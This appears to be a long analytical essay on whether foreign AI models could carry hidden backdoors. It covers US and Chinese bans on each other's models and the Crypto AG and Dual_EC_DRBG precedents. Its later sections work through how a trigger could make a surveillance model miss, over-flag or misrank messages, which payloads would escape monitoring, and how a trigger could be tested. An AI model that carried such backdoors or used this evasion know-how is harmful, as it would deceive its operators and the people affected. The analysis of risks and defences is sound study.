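The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further with Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed on 24 July 2026. The order took effect immediately, but DHS did not publish it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, until 20 October. It bars civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products or other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology, and requires them to remove any they already have. Contractors that find such a product in their government work must report it within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

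Most of the department's reasons are about data. DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where the law gives the government extensive access to companies' systems. The company collects personal information when people open accounts, and officials who typed sensitive material into its apps could be giving Beijing useful intelligence. DHS also warned that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*.

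Only one of the stated reasons is close to a claim about backdoors. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that DHS said the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities. To support this, the department cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. But the app is separate from the model, and an agency can run the weights on its own machines without the app, so flaws in the app are almost no evidence of flaws in the weights.

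The ban is also broader than the reasons given for it. It seems to cover a downloaded copy on an isolated network, which sends no prompts to China, and an American company's product built on such a copy. DHS may have wanted a simple rule that agencies could enforce without examining each installation. It may also have undisclosed concerns about the weights. In the interim, Mullin encouraged agencies to monitor traffic, improve logging and tighten controls on data leaving their networks, which suggests that leaks were the main concern. These measures would not reveal a model that was quietly giving wrong answers. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* adds that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

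Sabotage would do the most damage in military and intelligence systems, which the DHS order does not cover. The Department of War (the Pentagon's current name) and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders against DeepSeek. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), neither order gives reasons, and the DHS order is broader because it includes products that others have developed with DeepSeek's technology. Help Net Security had already reported in June that the Department of War barred employees and contractors from using Chinese models on government systems. The agencies might issue unexplained orders like these whether they had found something and kept it secret or had found nothing and were being cautious.

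### The House report of November 2026

Two US House committees made a stronger accusation in April 2026, when they opened an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China, said these models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities that put Americans' data and businesses at risk". His statement, quoted in Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, gives no example of such a vulnerability.

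The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published their joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November. It is strongest on adoption, because the committees obtained documents and briefings from three companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the main figures:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American infrastructure. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
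- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models in a "non-trivial" way, meaning that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one that is part of a larger system could take up to six months.
- Anysphere makes Cursor, whose coding model is based on Kimi. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

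Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over the preceding year on the main site for open models. On OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to different models, 60 per cent of American token requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). Neither figure measures how much companies use models that they download once and run privately, so the real extent of use is unknown.

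Price explains much of this. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. A year earlier, CAISI had reported that one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. These findings could both be true, because a model with a higher price per token may need fewer tokens to finish a task, and prices may have changed during the year. Officials have nevertheless argued both that Chinese models end up costing more and that American companies cannot resist the savings.

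The difficulty of tracking these models would also hamper a saboteur. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. If Congress needed a seven-month inquiry to learn where the models were running, the developers may not have known either, and they would struggle to tailor a payload to a system they didn't know about.

By November, Moolenaar's claim of "hidden vulnerabilities" had become more cautious. The committees state in their fifth finding that the models' "behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is true of current tests, but it doesn't show what is in the models. According to Bot Mutiny, the supporting evidence includes research like CrowdStrike's on insecure code and politically sensitive prompts, which did not establish intent.

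The committees' other evidence is about a different danger, in which an outsider uses a capable model to carry out an attack. They cite assessments by NIST and an American developer that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattacks by itself. For about $4,400, someone could cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. The chairmen also point to breaches at South Korean banks, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A bank could suffer such an attack without having any Chinese model on its own systems.

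Uren calls the discussion of security risks "a bit handwavy", which is a fair criticism of the evidence. He also argues that any AI system could have undetected problems, and that organisations should plan for them wherever a model was made. This argument is less convincing for a police force or an army, because a hostile state that supplies a model has a motive to harm them that a careless developer lacks.

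DoorDash's practices reassure him. The company told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats and checks model files against cryptographic hashes (short codes that change if anyone alters the file). A hash would reveal tampering after release but not a backdoor planted by the maker. Distrusting the outputs is the more useful precaution, but DoorDash can probably check a suspicious refund more easily than the ministry can reread every message its model has ranked low.

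The report also has a classified annex, so the committees may have better evidence than they published. Most of their public recommendations do not depend on finding a backdoor. The committees propose an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, systematic government evaluation of Chinese models, and bans on those models in federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Anysphere did not claim to have found a flaw in Kimi.

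The chairmen compare the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. Congress was warned about both companies in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove their equipment. This argument for acting early applies even if the models are harmless today, because a company that depends on a foreign supplier may find leaving slow and expensive. The think tank CNAS (2026) similarly claims that dependence gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

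### Warnings from Beijing

China has had less need for an order like the one against DeepSeek. Companies must get approval from the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, to legally offer a generative AI service there, and Help Net Security reports that no leading American model has it. This requirement favours Chinese developers and keeps American services out of the legal market without officials having to show that they are dangerous. It did not stop military researchers from downloading Llama to build ChatBIT.

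China's Ministry of State Security, which runs the country's intelligence service and secret police, has issued several public warnings. In July 2025 it warned about backdoors in foreign products, the most explicit use of the word by either government. That warning was about foreign products in general, so it is not evidence about the weights of any particular model. The ministry's August 2025 warning about polluted training data is more relevant, because an attacker can plant a backdoor through poisoned documents. But bad data can also damage a model without an attack, and Chinese developers who collect text from the web face the same problem as everyone else.

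In June 2026 the ministry warned about relay services, which pass users' requests to foreign models. A relay's operator and the foreign host can both read everything sent through the relay, so the obvious risk is that secrets leak. Either could also change an answer before it reaches the user and, as with any hosted model, would not need a backdoor to do so.

The most specific complaint from either side was a notice on Claude Code from China's national vulnerability database. Alibaba and other Chinese companies then banned the program. An outside security specialist backed the complaint, which is more independent support than any other official warning from either country has had. But the notice concerned data collection by ordinary program code, not by the model itself.

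In September 2026 Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, set out six major AI risks in the Cyberspace Administration's journal. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he began with the threat to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" from people who use AI to spread rumours and harmful information. He then named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI was making it faster to find software vulnerabilities and write malware. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

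Chen's other concerns included data leaks, American technology controls, algorithmic decisions in "social governance" and the effect of AI on military operations. A planted backdoor would be most harmful in social governance and the military, but Martin's account includes no warning about one. Chen's remarks about Mythos, like the American committees' remarks about Zhipu's model, are about what a foreign model could help an attacker do.

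Chinese officials have published less evidence than American officials. Only one Chinese claim, about Claude Code, includes a finding that outsiders could check, whereas CAISI published a comparison with numbers and named models. This may partly be because most leading American models are hosted, so Chinese examiners cannot inspect their weights, while American examiners can download DeepSeek's.

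### China's limits on its own models

Chen also described AI as an "international public good" and criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems". A month later, China's Ministry of Commerce was drafting its own export limits on "world-leading" language models, as Ding and Anderson reported.

The House committees regard open-weight distribution as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, after which Chinese developers will start to charge. They point out that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The draft rules partly fit this account, since a state can exploit dependence only by threatening to withhold something. But the rules could equally come from a worry that China's best models would help its adversaries, which is the usual reason for export controls.

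The United States had already cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, so officials in both supplier states have now considered openly restricting foreign access to models or done so. The draft rules also make it a little less likely that Beijing regards open weights mainly as a way to spread backdoors, because a state planning that would want its most attractive models on as many foreign machines as possible. This evidence is weak because the rules would leave older models in circulation.

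### How much of this is about hidden behaviour?

The table covers the main statements and measures discussed above, plus a joint advisory on distillation by three American agencies.

| Statement or measure | Main concern | Hidden behaviour in weights? |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek Unmasked*, April 2025 | Data sent to China, insecure app, censorship | Only censorship, which questions can expose |
| CAISI's evaluation, September 2025 | Performance, hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship | No |
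| DHS order, July 2026 | Data sent to China | One reason, supported by flaws in an app |
| War Department and intelligence orders, 2026 | No reasons published | Unknown |
| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, September 2026 | Copying of American models | No |
| House report, November 2026 | Dependence, market share, copying, cyberattacks | Part of one finding out of five |
| State Security warning, July 2025 | Backdoors in foreign products | Possibly, but not about models in particular |
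| State Security warning, August 2025 | Polluted training data | Possibly, since poisoned data can plant it |
| State Security warning, June 2026 | Relay services for foreign models | No |
| Vulnerability database notice, 2026 | Data collection by Claude Code | No |
| Chen's article, September 2026 | Political content, hacking, leaks | None in Martin's account |
| Draft export rules, October 2026 | Foreign access to China's best models | No |

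Four of the twelve touch on hidden behaviour that might be in a model's weights: the DHS order, the House report and the two Chinese warnings of 2025. The count depends on judgement, and someone who included covert censorship would add one or two from the American side. Much more of the published material is about data flows and market share. Semafor reports that American officials fear hidden backdoors that could send users' information out, a concern mostly about leaks, but adds that no solid evidence has ever established that such backdoors exist.

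Officials have both practical and self-interested reasons to concentrate on data. They can show where a server is and what the local law allows, but they cannot settle with current tests whether a large model contains a backdoor. A government can also justify a ban by pointing to a risk, without proving wrongdoing. And both countries supply models to the rest of the world, so an official who argued that a maker can hide sabotage in the weights would give foreign customers a reason to distrust his own country's models too.

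The United States and China can ban each other's models on suspicion and still use their own. A state that depends on imports would have no foundation model if it adopted both countries' restrictions. Most of the published warnings about data do not apply to the ministry, because it runs a downloaded model on isolated machines. Neither government has published a test the ministry could use to determine whether the weights are safe.

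## What does the Crypto AG case show?

Officials in Washington and Beijing mostly warn about what the other side might do. Crypto AG is the best-documented case of supplier states exploiting technology they sold to other governments, although it involved cipher machines instead of AI models. A cipher machine scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold such machines to more than 120 governments. From 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company and sold many of those governments machines whose messages the two services could read.

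The evidence is unusually good for an intelligence operation. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published an investigation based on an internal CIA history and German documents. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) quotes the CIA's description of the operation as the "intelligence coup of the century". The Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services (GPDel) then obtained the CIA history. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the delegation says it has no doubt that the history is authentic, though some details about Switzerland are wrong. The fullest public account is Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, by two Dutch specialists who gave the journalists technical advice.

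### From a handshake to ownership

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, made his fortune in the Second World War by selling the US Army the rights to a cipher machine. After the war the United States could read most countries' messages, largely because those countries used Hagelin's older machines. His new model, the CX-52, threatened to end that. In January 1950 his friend William Friedman, a leading US Army codebreaker, proposed that Hagelin sell only machines the Americans could read and let the CIA control sales of the secure ones, in return for $700,000.

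Friedman's superiors did not trust Hagelin and rejected the plan, but Hagelin acted as if they had accepted it. He passed on details of his customers and in 1952 sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to study. The National Security Archive, a Washington institute that collects declassified documents, calls the two men's understanding a "handshake deal". The CIA did not put it in writing until 1960, with a licence that paid Hagelin $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year. He could sell anything to NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland, while a list governed what he could sell to everyone else.

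At first the arrangement only kept good machines away from certain countries. In the mid-1960s, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, began designing the algorithms for Crypto AG's new machines. The company could then sell foreign ministries machines with a weakness the NSA had designed.

The CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG in June 1970, each taking half, for 25 million Swiss francs. That was about $5.8 million at the exchange rate of the time, though Crypto Museum converts it to about $7 million. A Liechtenstein holding company concealed the owners, and the German firm Siemens agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked.

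The BND sold its half of Crypto AG to the CIA in 1993 and 1994 for $17.1 million. The Daily Beast attributes the sale to fear of exposure. Crypto Museum adds that the company had stopped making good profits and that the Germans disliked spying on their European partners. The CIA stayed until 2018, when it sold off the company's assets.

### How the machines made messages readable

Crypto AG's electronic machines turned a secret key into a long stream of ones and zeros and combined it with the message. The recipient's machine produced the same stream from the same key and used it to recover the message. This is secure only if the stream looks random to anyone without the key. Peter Jenks, an NSA mathematician, found a way to generate a stream that looked random to others but that the NSA could predict.

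Jenks first tried the idea on the mechanical CX-52. If a customer set up the original machine badly, its pattern soon repeated, which made it easy to break. Jenks's version ran much longer before repeating, but it moved in a way he could predict. Crypto AG advertised it as more secure, and customers ordered many of them.

In nearly all the machines, the backdoor was just a weaker algorithm, and the NSA still needed powerful computers to exploit it. Suppose a weakness leaves 2^40 keys to try. A computer that tests a billion a second finishes in about 18 minutes. If a customer complains and the company supplies an "improved" algorithm that leaves 2^50 keys, the same search takes 13 days, and a faster computer can cut much of the added time. An algorithm without a backdoor that left 2^80 keys would take tens of millions of years. The company could therefore repeatedly sell customers stronger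 algorithms that the NSA could still break.

### What the access yielded

By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57 per cent of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and it estimated that without Crypto AG the figure would have been 29 per cent or less. Around 1980 it could read 96 per cent of the traffic from the electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced, but 7 per cent of the traffic from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor they did not control.

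The best intelligence came from Iran's messages. In 1988 the NSA deciphered 19,000 of them, between 80 and 90 per cent of the country's traffic. When the United States invaded Panama in 1989, it learned from deciphered messages that the country's ruler, General Manuel Noriega, was hiding in the Vatican's embassy. According to the National Security Archive's *CIA's Minerva Secret* (2020), the South American dictatorships of Operation Condor, a joint campaign against their opponents, also used Crypto AG machines. This raises the question of how much American officials knew about the campaign's killings at the time.

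Libya was also a target. In April 1986 a bomb killed three people at La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers. President Reagan told the public that Libya's mission in East Berlin had received orders for an attack and later reported its success to Tripoli. He did not say how he knew, but the details suggested that the Americans were reading Libyan messages. Iran, also a Crypto AG customer, questioned the company's salesman Hans Bühler about this.

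### How the secret nearly came out

Crypto AG's engineers caused problems for its owners well before Reagan's speech, because most of them did not know who they worked for and kept trying to make good machines. After the Syrian army found a weakness in its voice encryptor, Peter Frutiger, the head of research, gave it a secure algorithm, and the NSA lost access. The company's chief executive fired him in 1977, against the advice of the NSA, which feared what an angry former employee might say. Frutiger claimed in 2020 that he had known about the operation all along and had left for reasons of conscience. In 1979 another engineer, Jürg Spörndli, worked out how to break the company's best-selling machines with only 100 characters of known text.

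The owners eventually recruited a Swedish mathematics professor, Kjell Ove Widman, who knew the secret. He replaced his colleagues' strong algorithms with weaker ones and had to persuade them that this was necessary.

Frutiger's accusations led the Swiss federal police to open an inquiry in 1977. The army's signals specialists did not get a suspect machine until 1982, when they obtained one from a neighbouring country. A year later they reported that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the machine's circuits did not match its manual. Inspection can therefore fail to settle such a question even when specialists have the machine, its documentation and an insider's account of what to look for.

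The worst crisis began in March 1992, when Iran arrested Bühler on a sales trip and held him for nine months. It accused him of spying and bribery, among other things, but never mentioned rigged machines. The CIA later concluded that Iran had probably seized him to bargain for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested, so his arrest may not mean that Iran had found the backdoor. The BND secretly paid the $1 million bail. Crypto AG then dismissed Bühler, who took his suspicions to the press. The police questioned him and 20 other people linked to the company, of whom only two could describe any manipulation. They closed the inquiry in 1995 without finding out who owned the company.

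GPDel found that Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services were behind Crypto AG. The service told the police that it had no evidence of this, because it was learning to read messages encrypted by the weak machines itself and did not want to disturb its relations with the Americans.

### Why customers kept buying

Several customers found weaknesses. Italy and Egypt complained in 1976 and the Argentine navy in 1979. Each got a better algorithm, but messages encrypted with it could still be read. An accidental flaw in an algorithm looks much like a planted one, and the company always said the flaws were accidental. When Argentina realised after the Falklands War of 1982 that its enemies had broken its communications, Widman blamed an old voice scrambler and insisted that the digital machines were safe, and the Argentines accepted this and kept buying.

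Changing supplier offered limited protection. Egypt eventually switched to an Austrian company, Mils, which according to the CIA history was also under BND control. Chile threatened to switch to Datotek, an American firm, until Widman predicted that Datotek would not get an export licence. He was confident because the NSA had a say in the decision. Crypto Museum concludes that apart from Gretag, most makers of cipher machines were under somebody's control.

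The machines also protected governments against neighbours and rivals that lacked the NSA's mathematicians and computers, and for many customers that was the more pressing danger. In 1979 the Argentine navy cared less about why its machine was flawed than about exploiting the flaw against neighbouring countries that had bought the same model. After the Bühler affair several governments suspended or cancelled contracts, but according to The Washington Post's account of the CIA history, Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

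The Soviet Union and China never became customers. The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals* (2020) explains that they relied on their own cipher technology, while the typical customer had chosen not to develop any. Iraq was a customer until Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production. The operation therefore missed the main Cold War adversaries and worked best against countries that had to import cipher technology. States that cannot train their own foundation model are in much the same position today.

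### When someone else uses the backdoor

The owners could not stop others from exploiting the weakness. In 1978 Yugoslavia showed visiting Crypto AG staff that it had broken one of their machines. During the Falklands War the NSA refused to help Britain read Argentine messages, but the Dutch navy, which had independently worked out how to read them, shared its method with the British. The CIA history, as quoted by The Daily Beast, says customers paid to have their secrets read by "at least two (and possibly as many as five or six) foreign countries".

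In a later case, an intruder took over a suspected backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption needs for its keys. The NSA had a large part in designing it, and NIST approved it in 2006. The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying a point is easy, but working out the multiplier from the result is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the digits of the point sQ and uses sP to calculate its next secret number.

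In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out what would happen if whoever chose the points knew a number d for which P = dQ. That person could take the output sQ and calculate

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the generator's next secret number, from which an eavesdropper can calculate all its later output. The output leaves out 16 bits, so the eavesdropper also has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew d, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that it did, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

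Juniper Networks, an American company, had built Dual_EC_DRBG into its firewalls with a Q of its own. The firewalls were also meant to pass the output through a second generator, which should have made the weakness harmless, but a programming error kept it from running. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with a different one. They presumably knew the matching d, which would have let them read traffic that the firewalls were supposed to protect. Juniper discovered the change only in December 2015. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in the company's investigation blamed hackers linked to the Chinese government.

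Only someone who knew d could use the suspected backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. The intruders didn't need d because they could replace the constant it was tied to with one of their own. A model's maker could protect a backdoor with a digital signature and still lose control of it the same way, if an intruder swapped the key before the weights were released. A plain trigger, such as the village name and greeting, has no such protection, so anyone who learns it can use it.

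### Cipher machines and models

Customers could not see the weakness in a Crypto AG machine, because recipients still decrypted each message correctly while the NSA read it in transit. A model backdoor has to change an output to be useful, so each use produces a wrong answer that somebody might notice. Crypto AG is therefore a better precedent for spying through a hosted model, whose operator can read every query, than for sabotage through downloaded weights. The case gives some support to officials who worry mainly about where data goes.

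Neither a rigged cipher machine nor a backdoored model needs to send data to its maker. Crypto AG's customers sent their scrambled messages over radio and other links that the NSA could intercept. The ministry's isolated machines transmit nothing, so a supplier can't spy on them this way. Sabotage only requires a signal to get in, and the trigger can be inside a message that the police collect. But the saboteur gets no signal back. The NSA could calculate what share of each country's traffic it was reading, and it found out when Frutiger's repair stopped it from reading Syria's. A model's maker might not know whether its backdoor had survived the ministry's fine-tuning until it needed to use it.

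The owners of Crypto AG could also choose a different machine for each customer, and they gave Sweden and Switzerland strong algorithms and Iran weak ones. After the complaints of 1976, the company gave each customer a separate algorithm. The services even planned different manuals, so that customers would have different ideas of how to use the same machine safely. An open-weight model is the same file for everybody, including the supplier state's own agencies, so its maker can aim the attack only by choosing a trigger that only the target is likely to encounter. A licensed copy prepared for a single ministry is much closer to what Crypto AG sold.

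When someone found a weakness in a Crypto AG machine, the company's owners could usually replace it with a subtler one, because customers came back to the company for the repair. They did this twice for the HC-500 series alone, in 1979 and 1981. The maker of a downloaded model has one chance to plant a backdoor in each version, and the buyer can then retrain the file without asking. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much of a backdoor retraining removes, but the maker can restore what is lost only if the buyer downloads a new version, which many will do because newer models are better.

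Retraining also differs from what a Crypto AG customer could do because the user doesn't have to understand the flaw. A ministry that fine-tunes its model for ordinary reasons may damage a backdoor without knowing it exists, whereas Egypt had to suspect an algorithm before it could demand a better one.

In one respect, a model would be easier to rig than a cipher machine. Spörndli and his colleagues exposed weak algorithms because a good mathematician could see the flaws by reading the design, and Widman spent years explaining why the company's best work had to go. Nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights, so a few people who controlled the last stage of training might not have to deceive their colleagues at all.

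Crypto AG's sales depended on hiding who owned it. Governments that would never have bought a cipher machine from the CIA trusted a company in neutral Switzerland. Every buyer knows the nationality of DeepSeek and Meta, so a ministry that worries about China can at least take precautions against a Chinese model. (Relabelled models such as Rakuten AI 3.0 are a partial exception.) But for its first eighteen years, until 1970, Crypto AG really did belong to Hagelin, and a customer who traced every share would have found nothing wrong. Hagelin had a private understanding with a foreign service, some of it never written down. A government could have the same kind of understanding with a model's maker today, and knowing where the company has its headquarters would not reveal it.

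Every check that GPDel reviewed found that Crypto AG had sold the Swiss authorities only secure machines, although another company had sold them insecure ones. GPDel credits this to Swiss specialists who could test the machines and sometimes influence their design, and it doubts that a state can do that with a foreign supplier. It concludes that the federal government can get secure encryption only from a domestic industry. A state that imports its foundation model because it has no such industry cannot rely on domestic suppliers, but it can still train specialists to examine the models it buys.

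## What could a trigger do inside a repression system?

If the interior ministry's specialists examine their foreign model and miss the backdoor, what the trigger can do depends mostly on the system around the model: which messages reach it, who reads its output and how they respond.

Chinese censorship shows roughly how such a system works. ASPI describes keyword filters that block posts or set them aside, AI systems that screen far more material than people could read, and human moderators who decide borderline cases. The search company Baidu sells a platform that sorts posts into high-risk and standard queues and leaves satire and coded speech to people. Baidu claims the platform also logs every decision and feeds reviewers' corrections back into the model's training. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a similar division of labour in the systems China exports. According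 to leaked files, AI flags users or traffic as suspicious, and human analysts review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do.

Language models may be taking over more of this work. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) discusses a leaked censorship dataset of unknown origin. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at UC Berkeley, says a language model trained on instructions like those in the dataset would censor more efficiently and precisely than keyword filters and manual review.

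### From the sender to the model

Anyone who can send a message that the ministry intercepts can supply the trigger. That could be an agent of the supplier state, a member of a group it wants to protect, or someone who has no idea that the wording matters. A trigger based on a date needs no sender. Disconnecting the ministry's machines from the internet does not keep these messages out, because the ministry itself brings them in.

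The trigger may not reach the model intact, though. In the ministry's case it consists of a village name and a greeting. If the message also contained a banned phrase, a keyword filter might remove the message before it reached the model. Machine translation would probably keep the village name but could turn a distinctive local greeting into "hello", and a summary would probably leave the greeting out. A trigger based on meaning is more likely to survive, but a general meaning also appears in more innocent messages, so the backdoor is more likely to activate by accident.

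Translation matters most when a state is monitoring a minority. ASPI finds that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for effective monitoring, and that the Chinese state is funding specialised models to fill the gap. A ministry with the same problem could translate messages before passing them to the foreign model, which may destroy the trigger, or it could build a separate model for that language, so the foreign model would never process them.

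A secret phrase that hides messages would be dangerous for the dissidents who used it. They could not know whether the backdoor had survived the ministry's fine-tuning. If the ministry later discovered the phrase, it could search its archive for everyone who had used it, including people who used it by chance.

### Five million messages a day

In a hypothetical case, the ministry's model screens 5 million messages a day and flags 5,000 of them. The ministry's 200 reviewers each read 25 messages a day, so they can check every flagged message.

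Now suppose the model has a backdoor that flags any message containing a certain phrase, and the phrase occurs in 1 per cent of messages. The backdoor would produce 50,000 flags a day, ten times what the reviewers can read, and ordinary flags would bring the total to about 55,000. If the reviewers chose from these at random, they would read only about 450 of the nearly 5,000 messages that the model would have flagged anyway. If they tried to read every flagged message in an eight-hour day, the time for each would fall from about 19 minutes to less than two.

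The ministry would notice this within hours. ASPI describes dashboards that Chinese compliance teams use to watch for sudden rises in sensitive keywords, and a simple count of flags would be enough here. Because about nine in ten flagged messages would contain the same phrase, an analyst could quickly find the cause and tell the system to ignore flags on messages that contain it. But anyone could then evade the system by adding the phrase to a message.

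A payload that stops the model from flagging certain messages is much harder to notice. If a group sends 20 messages a day with the trigger, the daily number of flagged messages falls from 5,000 to 4,980. Even if messages arrived at random, that number would vary by about 70 from day to day, and real traffic varies more. The ministry could have reviewers read a random sample of unflagged messages, but a daily sample of 1,000 would occupy 40 reviewers, a fifth of the staff, and would include one of the 20 about once every 250 days. The reviewer would then have to recognise that an apparently ordinary message should have been flagged.

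A payload that ranks messages wrongly has almost no effect when the reviewers read every flag, but it becomes useful when they can't. During a protest, flags might double to 10,000, and the reviewers would reach only the top half of the list. The payload could then keep a message from being read just by moving it from, say, 4,000th place to 5,001st. Law expects censorship systems to be at greater risk of overload during unrest, so wrong ranking would do the most damage when the ministry most needed the model.

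A model can disclose information only if its output can carry it. The ministry's model returns only a score, so it cannot send a list of informants. A model that writes summaries could include a name that should have stayed secret, but on an isolated network the name would reach only the officials who read the summary.

| Payload | Effect on the ministry | Visibility | Effect on the people it watches |
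|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to flag | It misses selected messages | Very low, because nobody reads most unflagged messages | Some avoid attention, but the trigger may later identify them |
| Flagging too much | Reviewers fall behind | High if the trigger is common | False suspicion, questioning or arrest |
| Ranking wrongly | Reviewers run out of time before they reach selected messages | Low, because a slightly wrong score looks like ordinary error | Each message that moves down the list lets another move up |
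| Disclosing information | It exposes informants, cases or methods | Depends on where the output goes | Private messages and names reach more people |

Outsiders can learn what a censorship system blocks even if its model is isolated. Law describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping and "immortality". The message disappeared from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. A second user tried the same phrase and confirmed that WeChat was blocking it. A saboteur could use the same method to test whether a backdoor's trigger still worked. The interior ministry only reads messages and does not block them, so a saboteur could not test a trigger there in this way.

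### What happens to people who are flagged?

The calculation above assumes that officials treat a large number of false flags as a fault. But police in China's Xinjiang region have acted on large numbers of flags. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combines data about residents and flags people it classes as potentially threatening. According to Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020), officials then assess these people using other information as well, and send some to political education camps and other facilities.

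The platform's criteria include much lawful behaviour. Human Rights Watch found that using more electricity than "normal" could prompt an investigation. Its account of the IJOP's app (Human Rights Watch, 2019) lists 51 internet tools that the authorities considered suspicious, including WhatsApp, and reports that a person could attract suspicion because a relative had a new phone number.

In a leaked police bulletin, officials identified more than 40,000 users of Kuai Ya, a file-sharing app, for investigation and possible detention, according to an Associated Press report carried by The Quint. The bulletin listed 32 of them, fewer than one in 1,000, as belonging to "terrorist organisations". Human Rights Watch quotes official documents as saying that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken", which suggests that the authorities wanted as many detentions as possible. They may therefore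 have accepted a result that an engineer would regard as a failure of the filter.

ASPI reports that early versions of the platform also misidentified some people or wrongly classed them as "high risk", and that police were under orders to follow the system unquestioningly. A backdoor that falsely flagged residents of one village could therefore have led to their arrest without the police treating the flags as a malfunction. Sabotage aimed at the state would then have harmed the villagers first.

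Much of the technology behind this surveillance was imported. American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state, according to an Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025). It covers what the companies sold and how the police used it, and is not evidence of sabotage.

Officials may also find it easier to agree with a model than to overrule it. Shanghai's prosecutors use an AI case-handling system, to which they added DeepSeek in March 2025. According to a Chinese account that ASPI quotes, prosecutors have to give reasons and complete an approval form if they want to drop a case when the system recommends prosecution, or if they prefer probation when it recommends prison. In both cases, the extra work falls on the official who wants to be more lenient. Defence lawyers also have little chance of finding an error. Two academics with access to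 an earlier Shanghai system found that prosecutors gave defendants its final recommendation without fully disclosing its data, models or accuracy.

### What would limit the damage?

Human review works best against false flags, if reviewers have time to read the messages and are allowed to disagree with the model. It does little about missed messages, because reviewers mainly see what the model selects. Reading all 5 million messages would take 200,000 people, but reading a daily sample would take only 40. In the Chinese job advertisements that ASPI collected, content reviewers most often earned 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, so the 40 would cost roughly $17,000 to $34,000 a month.

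Older rule-based filters do not depend on the model's weights, so a list of banned words or watched senders still works when the trigger is present, unless the ministry lets the model overrule it. But someone has to keep the list current, and people learn to evade it. Chinese users keep inventing homophones, puns and euphemisms, as Law describes, and these make AI censorship less reliable too.

A second model from another supplier is a better check on missed messages. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a hidden loyalty in one company's model is unlikely to appear in another's, because one attacker would have to get into both companies. The same reasoning applies to triggers. If each model flags 5,000 messages and they agree on 4,000, the ministry has 6,000 to read and needs 40 more reviewers. It also has to pay to run both models. If it saves money by reading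 only the 4,000 on which they agree, either model can hide a message by not flagging it. The second model must also have a separate origin, which rules out a "national" model built on the first one's weights.

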